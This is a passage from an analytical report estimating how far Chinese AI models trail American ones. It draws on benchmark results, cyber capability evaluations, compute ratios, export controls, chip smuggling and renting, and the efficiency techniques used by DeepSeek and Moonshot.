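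Epoch provides the best support for CAISI. It uses a different mix of tests and gives V4 149.2 points, just under GPT-5's 150. On Epoch's scores, the lag was about six and a half months if GPT-5 counts as V4's equal, and eight and a half if it doesn't. The short estimates come from other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, gave V4 44 points on its Intelligence Index, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart by yaroslavvb, matches that score to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is only 2.2 months older than V4. The estimated lag for V4 therefore ranges from about two months to more than eight, depending on the tests used.

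The same thing happened with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were at most two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2's, and that model was six months old. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test made from real software bugs, and by 36 points on CAISI's private PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language.

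Training for the public test may not explain all of that difference. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the public test but trailed it by 17 points on PortBench, which can be explained without suspecting Anthropic of cheating. Scores on PortBench seem to depend on something that varies a lot between models, whoever makes them. Still, the Chinese models do worse on it than any of the large American ones. CAISI's earlier evaluation of a Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, showed a similar pattern without a private test. The model scored 93% on one mathematics competition, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a cyber test where GPT-5 solved 74%.

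### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

When Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps), according to Axios. Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points, which placed it third in the world, three points behind Fable 5. Judged by these rankings alone, the lag had almost gone.

A week later the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a working attack from each of 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets partial credit for earlier stages, such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't be able to read. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which lets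 an attacker run any code they choose on the victim's machine. K3 reached that level in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models in the comparison reached it in an average of 20.

The gap looks narrower in the partial scores than in the comparison of zero against 20. K3 earned 32% of the available credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In CAISI's slightly earlier run of the same benchmark, Opus 4.8 earned 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 57%. K3 completed many of the early stages but failed at the end, where the steps are hardest.

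The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times in ten for the best publicly released American models.

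UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. They capped each attempt on the network at 100 million tokens, which may hold back a model that needs more tokens for each step. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore measures ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with each model.

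Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks Moonshot may have tuned K3 to the standard benchmarks, making it somewhat worse at other tasks. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the cyber results are consistent with his view. Heavy distillation could also make K3's results this uneven. So could too little training on long tasks, because attacking a network takes far more consecutive correct steps than building a web page that voters like.

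Cyber is not always where Chinese models are furthest behind, however. The UK institute compared open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 narrow cyber tests. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2 and V4 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 most closely matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is 4.3 months older, and CAISI found the same match in its own assessment. The lag is longest where a model has to carry out many steps without help, as on The Last Ones. There, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older, and V4 did worse than another model that was seven months older.

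### From years to months, and the widening since October

In 2023 a common estimate put China two to three years behind. No Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, so the estimate was a forecast of how long that would take. The first one passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release and in about half the predicted time. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, was almost ten months behind on yaroslavvb's chart. R1, released within weeks of V3, came much closer.

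Most of the fall in the lag from years to months had happened by early 2025, and the lag has since moved up and down with individual releases. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on Epoch's latest scores no Chinese model beat it until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nine months later. In the first half of 2026 American executives and officials took comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios, until K3 cut the lag to between four and five months on Epoch's scores. The lag is therefore much less regular than Mahmood's argument about distillation requires.

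The gap has widened since October 2026. On 8 December the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points, while the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47. No Chinese model was in the top ten. These figures come from a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap was 18 points, compared with four in January.

The index changed during the year, so comparing January with December mixes changes in the models with changes in the tests. The version that Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October gives more weight to long tasks and raises the share of tests with non-public questions or answers from 45% to 60%. Chinese models fall furthest behind on these tests. In a test of independent research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 13%. On realistic software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and V4.1 Flash,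 the best open-weight model at the time, 28%. The new tests revealed a weakness that the old ones had mostly missed; the Chinese models themselves hadn't got worse.

Artificial Analysis's scores for earlier dates show how much depends on timing and on the version:

| Date (2026) | Best American model | Chinese model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 60 | 44 (best open-weight) | 16 |
| July | 60 | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 |
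| Late October, new version | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| 8 December, new version | 65 | 47 (MiniMax-M4) | 18 |

An intermediate version in September, also harder than the July one, had already lowered every model's score. Artificial Analysis then gave the two leading American models 53 points each and GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-best open-weight model, 42.

The last two rows of the table use the same tests, so the difference between them is a real change. In six weeks, the American frontier gained seven points and the Chinese frontier gained one. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42, ten points more than its predecessor but still below the best models from Moonshot and MiniMax.

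The gap in points can grow by half without the lag in months growing as much. If the leaders speed up, a follower who stays exactly six months behind will fall further behind in points. But the lag in months has probably grown too. The best Chinese score barely moved between late October and early December, and each day without improvement adds a day to the lag, which suggests an increase of roughly a month. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months, which would be above Epoch's average but well within its historical range.

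Tang Jie suspected in January that the gap might be widening, which was wrong about the summer but looks more accurate now. The autumn's widening covers only six weeks, though, during which all three leading American labs released new models. K3 cut the lag by almost three months in a day, and another Chinese release as strong would undo the widening.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All of these lags depend on which models count. Epoch's index covers models that it can test, and CAISI's eight months compares publicly released ones. If American labs hold their best models back for longer than Chinese labs do, the true lag is longer:

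true lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

If a Chinese model comes out six months after an American model of equal ability, and the American lab waited four months before release while the Chinese lab waited one, the true lag is nine months.

OpenAI's o3 shows how much this can matter. According to Epoch, OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5 passed it nine months after the release, which was 13 months after the announcement, and o3 must have existed in some form before the announcement.

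CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes rare results for a restricted model, Mythos Preview, which CAISI had access to. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, the best public American model in the comparison scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Counting Mythos Preview would therefore make America's lead in writing exploits look much larger. On PortBench, counting it would make almost no difference, since it scored 80% and GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 78%. A restricted model can be far ahead of public models in one skill and nearly level with them in another, so adding a fixed number of months to the gap can't account for unreleased models.

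Less is known about how long Chinese labs wait before releasing their models. Moonshot and Z.ai need customers, so they have good reason to release quickly, while Alibaba and ByteDance are under less pressure to do so. The lag of 12 to 18 months given in DeepSeek's leaked minutes is longer than any public measurement from 2026. Allowing a few months for models that American labs had built but not released would account for part of the difference.

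## How much computing power each side has

According to leaked minutes, DeepSeek has about a twentieth of the compute of the leading American AI companies, but most estimates of the gap between the two countries are smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production records, finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. The China analyst Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a post for the research group Forethought, puts it at 9 to 1. Secondary accounts credit the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, with a projection of about 8 to 1.

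Counting only what Chinese companies own makes the gap much wider. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that Chinese-owned compute in 2026 will be less than 5% of American-owned compute, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. This count includes American companies' data centers abroad and excludes the compute that Chinese companies rent. King estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could raise China's total by over 60%, which would lower the ratio to about 12 to 1.

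National totals are a poor guide to how much compute any one lab can use. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier labs. In 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Given America's 9 to 1 lead nationally, that would mean the Chinese lab's share of China's compute is about 2.6 times the American lab's share of America's.

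The Institute for Progress projection seems to show the opposite, reportedly giving a ratio of 10 to 1 between the five largest labs on each side, which is wider than its national ratio. That figure and the 3.5 to 1 ratio between the leading labs can both be right only if one Chinese lab has most of the five Chinese labs' compute. If five American labs have 20 units of compute each and five Chinese labs have 10 units between them, the largest Chinese lab would need 5.7 of those 10 units to bring the ratio down to 3.5 to 1. It would need even more if the leading American lab is larger than average. A large internet company that rents heavily abroad might come close to that share, but the figures may also differ because one includes rented chips and the other doesn't.

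The gap also depends on which Chinese lab is compared. ByteDance and Alibaba can afford far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot, yet DeepSeek and Moonshot have released several of the best Chinese models. The ratio of American to Chinese compute may be 3.5 for the Chinese company with the most compute, but it is 20 for one that has often been ahead of other Chinese labs.

### The export controls

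American controls on chip-making tools date from 2019 and those on AI chips from October 2022. Washington tightened them in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Egan (2025), *Global Compute and National Security*. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed but had slower connections. A year later Washington dropped the connection test, so the rule covered those chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes much more slowly but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models for users than to training them. In December 2024 Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data.

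In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but reversed that decision after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the White House, according to City Journal.

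The next concession was larger. In January 2026, Washington began considering applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the current Blackwell chips, and labs can train frontier models on it. The Institute for Progress estimated that with Hopper chips, Chinese labs could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money.

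In July, the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. By then Beijing was also restricting the trade, granting import licences case by case. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

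Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. It then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason.

Two days later, a new rule on rented chips took effect. Until then, a data center in a permitted country could buy Nvidia's best chips and lease access to Chinese customers, as TechSpot explains. The new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the receiving data center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule brings remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments (BIS (2026)).

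The threshold is low enough that about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 rates about 15,800. Data centers count together if they are networked to work as one. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips could be diverted from there.

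Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. As of early December 2026, Blackwell chips are still off limits to Chinese buyers, Nvidia has stopped the permitted H200 sales, and most existing rental contracts are probably still running.

### Where Chinese labs get their chips

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, which implies a total of about two million. Most of the rest must have come from Chinese manufacturers and from legal purchases, some made before the rules covered those chips. The licensed sales of autumn 2026 would add about 4% to the total.

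The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the rest of China's stock is held fixed, smuggled chips make up 18% to 55% of the total. This uncertainty alone could put a national ratio of 9 to 1 anywhere between about 6 to 1 and 11 to 1. Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can differ for other reasons.

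Renting is easier to document because much of it was legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 more. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their large models in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese remote access to foreign chips at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026. That would add about 50% to the two million China had at home at the end of 2025, close to King's 60%. The same report forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it appeared three weeks before the new American rule. INF Tech's cluster is several times the size that now requires a license.

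Foreign data centers also help Chinese labs because they can run the labs' open-weight models. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure now does much to spread these models. The labs get users without supplying the chips, but they give up some of the income.

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that America's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expected them to be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If the fivefold difference also held for the average chip, Huawei would be making about a fifth as many chips as Nvidia.

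Both shortfalls result from the export controls. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it uses older equipment that takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Memory may limit production even more. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

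Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by connecting very large numbers of them. Its newest Atlas systems link 15,488 chips with optical cables, but Huawei has postponed selling its chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). One of the country's largest AI data centers is Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, nearly as much as the world's largest AI supercomputer used in March 2025. Yet it has only 7% of the computing capacity of today's largest data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

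### From a ratio to a lag

A compute ratio of R predicts a lag of log R ÷ log g years, where g is the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year. The difficulty is choosing g. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, which is the common estimate, g is about 7.6. The less reliable estimate of tenfold for methods would make it 25. A value of 12, between the two, corresponds to methods improving threefold a year and training compute growing fourfold. Training compute can grow faster than supercomputer performance because labs can also train for longer or use several supercomputers at once.

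The table gives the predicted lag in months.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | R = 3.5 | R = 10 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6-fold | 7 | 14 | 18 |
| 12-fold | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| 25-fold | 5 | 9 | 11 |

The public lag in 2026 has mostly been between four and nine months. A compute ratio of 3.5 predicts lags in that range at any of these growth rates, while a ratio of 10 predicts too long a lag unless growth is very fast. With 12-fold growth, a lag of four and a half months implies a ratio of about 2.5 and a lag of nine months implies about 6.5, so Chinese labs are performing as if they had between a sixth and two-fifths of the leaders' compute.

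Parrack's ratio may not explain the lag, which has often depended on DeepSeek and Moonshot. At a ratio of 20, DeepSeek should have been at least 11 months behind, but CAISI measured a lag of eight months for its V4. Either the leaked ratio overstates DeepSeek's disadvantage or something other than chips made up the difference. If g is 12, an eight-month lag corresponds to a ratio of just over 5, so DeepSeek would have needed to get nearly four times as much from each unit of compute as the American leaders did. Better methods and training on American models' outputs could each account for some of that.

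The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, and that both labs put the same share of their chips into their best model, grow at the same rate and use equally good methods. If a Chinese lab's methods are instead six months old, and methods improve threefold a year, its compute is about 1.7 times less effective, so a ratio of 3.5 becomes about 6. With 12-fold annual growth, the predicted lag rises from six months to almost nine.

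The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so large changes in the ratio have modest effects on the lag. With 12-fold growth, each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months, whether it goes from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20. Errors in the compute estimates therefore matter less than they seem to. For example, a ratio of 9 to 1 instead of 7 to 1 lengthens the lag by about one month.

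### Training, experiments and users

Labs use compute to train their best models, run experiments and serve users. China has plenty for a single training run. DeepSeek's larger V4 model took about 10²⁵ operations to pre-train. At a typical 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about a month. That many H100s would be half a percent of China's computing power at the end of 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues on similar grounds that export controls limit China's AI industry as a whole more than they limit individual training runs. RAND also expected China to match American models that year, but it did not, although DeepSeek's R1 had come close in January.

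A shortage of compute probably affects experiments most, because a lab can't easily cut what it uses to serve users or to train its final model. Customers leave if the service is slow, and a competitive model needs a large final training run. Suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve users, 20 for final training and 40 for experiments. A Chinese lab with 3.5 times less has about 29 units. If it uses 15 to serve users and 7 for final training, it has 7 left for experiments, and the American lab has almost six times as many. These numbers are invented, but Lin's remark that Alibaba uses most of its chips to serve customers suggests that experiments really are short of compute.

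A shortage of compute will slow AI research more as AI systems do more of the research. A lab can then use chips in place of some of its researchers by running more copies of a model that writes code and tests ideas. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That rate can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

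Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs' models are equally capable. The gain is smaller than the advantage because research can't be divided up perfectly, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In this estimate, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so four times the chips would double it. Parrack offers the figure only as a rough guess, to support an argument that America has room to slow its frontier research for safety.

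If the estimate is right, the lag should grow over time. Suppose the American lab's methods improve threefold in a year and the Chinese lab's only 1.8-fold, because it works 1.9 times more slowly. After a year, the American lab's advantage in effective compute would grow from 3.5-fold to 5.9-fold, and the predicted lag from six months to eight and a half. This assumes that the Chinese lab learns nothing from anyone else. In practice it reads papers and hires people, and the more it learns that way, the less American research speed matters. The widening since October fits the prediction but is too recent to test it.

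### Could China pool its chips?

AI Futures Project's forecast of a short lag depends on China pooling its chips while America's stay scattered. In its scenario, China starts pooling them in 2026 and brings together two-thirds of its compute.

If America has 9 units of compute and China has 1, a pooled Chinese project would have 0.67. Based on AI Futures Project's 2025 shares, OpenAI would have between 0.6 and 1.2 units and Google about 1.8. The Chinese project would have roughly as much compute as the low estimate for OpenAI and a little over a third as much as Google. Cutting the ratio from 3.5 to 2 would shorten the predicted lag from about six months to a little over three.

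Pooling the chips would be much harder than adding them up. Many belong to companies that need them for paying customers. Smuggled chips are probably spread over many sites, and engineers would have to make several generations of Nvidia chips work alongside Huawei's, which need different software. Beijing can't requisition data centers that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, and from February the owners may need an American licence to keep serving those companies. Experiments can run on scattered chips, but the largest training runs work best on one site or a few well-connected ones, and even Horinger is small by American standards. Beijing showed no public sign of pooling chips in 2026, and the strongest Chinese models that year came from competing companies.

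If America pooled its own chips in response, the national ratio would apply again. Even if it didn't, a pooled project would leave China very little compute for anything else. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research, one American lab could match that effort and the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5).

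### Have the controls slowed China or spurred it?

The controls explain only part of the ratio. Chinese labs, especially the start-ups, are also short of capital, as Chan told Congress. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for chips out of their other businesses, so the controls probably limit them more than capital does. At 12-fold annual growth, the controls account for about three months of lag if they have halved the compute that Chinese labs would otherwise have, and nearly seven months if they have cut it to a quarter.

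The chip gap seems to have widened, while the lag has shown no clear trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave America about 75% of the performance in its dataset in March 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1, compared with 7 or 9 to 1 in late 2026. This is at most weak evidence against the compute explanation. The dataset covers large installations rather than all chips, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Even if they were, going from 5 to 9 should add less than three months to the lag, and Kimi K3 alone cut it by that much in a day.

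The argument that export controls spurred China includes one claim about models and another about chips. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes the narrower gap between models to efficiency, but with more chips, the same engineers could have used the same methods in larger training runs.

The claim about chips has better evidence behind it. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, finds that Beijing made domestic capability a top priority, especially in the face of American controls. Chinese manufacturers have since taken much of the market that Nvidia lost. When Washington blocked the H20, CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* warned that such measures might gain time but were not a strategy. So far they do seem to have gained time. Huawei has had government support and more customers than it can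 supply, but it still makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia. The Institute for Progress doubts that selling Nvidia chips to China would slow its domestic industry much. If that is right, Beijing would be building its own chips with or without the controls, and the controls mainly affect how much compute Chinese labs have in the meantime.

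## How far better algorithms make up for fewer chips

If DeepSeek has only a twentieth of the American leaders' compute, it must get nearly four times as much out of each unit, because its V4 model was only eight months behind theirs. Chinese labs describe their methods in unusual detail, so outsiders can see how they save compute and roughly how much.

Some methods reduce the compute needed to train a model, which directly raises a lab's effective compute. Others reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. These save less compute in pre-training, but they free chips that would otherwise serve customers. They also speed up reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate huge numbers of long answers.

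### How the methods work

Mixture-of-experts layers save compute in both training and use. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to the few it scores highest. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. A conventional model of the same size applies every weight to every token, so it would need about 18 times as many operations. The true saving is smaller, because the conventional model would also be more capable.

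The hard part is keeping all the experts busy. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Labs used to discourage this with a penalty during training, but that also interferes with learning to predict text. For V3, DeepSeek instead raised or lowered each expert's score by a fixed step, depending on its recent load. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and with so many experts a fixed step adjusts too slowly. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot calculates each correction directly from the spread of the router's scores.

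Running a model also takes a lot of memory. As the model generates text, it stores a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, which attention uses for each new token. The cache grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory long before the chip runs out of computing power. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in May 2024, stores one short compressed record per token instead of the full keys and values. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the resulting cache at about 93.3% smaller than with standard attention. Memory that held the caches of ten long conversations could then hold about 150.

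V3's engineers also did most of the arithmetic in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. A chip can perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and the numbers take up half the memory. Rounding errors can build up, so DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately to fit them into the narrow range that 8 bits can represent. Chinese labs have since gone further, with Moonshot AI training K3 to work with 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onward. But Patel and colleagues point out that leading American labs had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time before V3, so DeepSeek was catching up with them on this.

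Experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips and back. This was a problem for V3 because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which have slower connections, so DeepSeek had the chips compute and communicate at the same time. In V4 the engineers split the experts into waves, so that the chips process one wave while the tokens for the next are still on their way. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this makes the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, and that the engineers tested it on Nvidia and Huawei chips. They calculate that V4 needs only one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that anything beyond this adds little. This method substitutes for the restricted hardware, so a lab with unrestricted chips probably gains less from it.

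Sparse attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V3.2, reduces the computation that grows with the square of the text's length. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a relevance score, and the model then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring tokens. The indexer still has to process every earlier token, but each score takes little computation. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot adopted the method for K3.1 Pro in November 2026, in a version that selects up to 2,048 tokens at a time. That is about 0.2% of a million-token text.

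V4 compresses the cache before selecting from it. In some layers, it merges the entries for each small group of neighboring tokens into one and uses only the most relevant merged entries. In others, it merges much larger groups and uses all the merged entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed, because they usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs a cache only 10% the size of V3.2's, and the smaller one, V4 Flash, needs 7%. On short texts, the savings are much smaller.

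*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two further steps. Several layers share one cache of the distant text, and the second half of the network builds its own cache from the first half's output. Most of a prompt's tokens can therefore skip the second half, which nearly halves the work of reading a long prompt. The cache takes up 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4 Flash's and 1/437 of the first DeepSeek model's. A million-token conversation therefore needs less than a gigabyte, compared with almost 390 gigabytes in the first model's format.

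In three-quarters of K3's layers, Moonshot instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. For each new token, the layer looks up what the table already holds for that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in the difference, while older contents gradually fade. A table of fixed size can't hold everything, so Moonshot put a full-attention layer after every three Delta layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model, describes an independent test of Delta Attention in test models with 5 to 15 billion weights, where it replaced the similar mechanism in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, a modest gain over a mechanism that was already efficient.

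DeepSeek and Moonshot have also changed how information passes between layers. In V4, DeepSeek widened the channel that carries it and added a mathematical constraint that stops signals from growing as they pass through. In K3, each layer can draw directly on the outputs of much earlier ones. Raschka reports that this improves results slightly but consistently and raises the cost of training by about 4%.

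### What V3's $5.6 million paid for

The rule of six operations per active weight per token gives V3's training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of H800 time for the full training. At $2 an hour, roughly what renting the chips would have cost, that comes to $5.576 million.

The hours are believable because they imply that each chip performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around a third of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) starts from general formulas for training costs and predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million hours. It concludes that DeepSeek's architecture follows earlier scaling laws. V3 took little computing time to train because it used few weights per token and its engineers wasted little,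 which explains the figure without any secret technique.

But $5.576 million was only part of the cost of developing V3, as DeepSeek itself said, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. The figure leaves out earlier research, trial runs, salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the earlier models that V3's methods came from. It also leaves out the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. According to Osmonbekov, American agencies add that DeepSeek could understate the cost because it had trained on American models' outputs.

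Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. On these estimates, the final training run of V3 used less than 2% of the compute that the H800s and H100s alone can provide in a year. Some of the rest went to trading and to serving users, but the experiments behind V3 must have used far more compute than one would guess from the final run. Developing multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months. Liang's claim that exploratory research needs very few chips may be true of coming up with an idea, but proving that the idea works in a large model takes more chips.

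Comparing the $5.6 million with an American lab's whole budget is therefore misleading. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at tens of millions of dollars. They also cite an estimate that methods improve fourfold a year. If Claude cost $25 million to train, an equally good model would cost $12.5 million by December at that rate, or about $8 million at the tenfold rate suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If V3 was as good as Claude, it cost less than these figures by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.2. That would be excellent engineering, but not far off the trend. Interconnects judged that only three to five other labs in the world had carried out similar optimizations well, which put DeepSeek among the best labs but did not show that it was ahead of the others.

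### How fast methods improve

The usual estimate of threefold progress a year comes largely from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

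In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where these gains had come from by removing innovations from a small modern model and measuring how much each had contributed. Together, the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and innovations known from other papers added another factor of less than ten, far short of the 22,000-fold total. Most of the rest came from the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, and including it brought the gain they could explain to nearly 7,000-fold. Most of the other innovations they tested helped about equally at every size.

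A method whose benefit grows with scale favors the lab with more compute. Suppose one lab can afford 10²⁵ operations and another 10²⁴, and a new method doubles efficiency at the smaller size but quadruples it at the larger. The effective compute of the smaller lab rises to the equivalent of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and that of the larger lab to 4 × 10²⁵. Both labs have adopted the same method, and the gap between them has gone from 10 to 1 to 20 to 1. In general:

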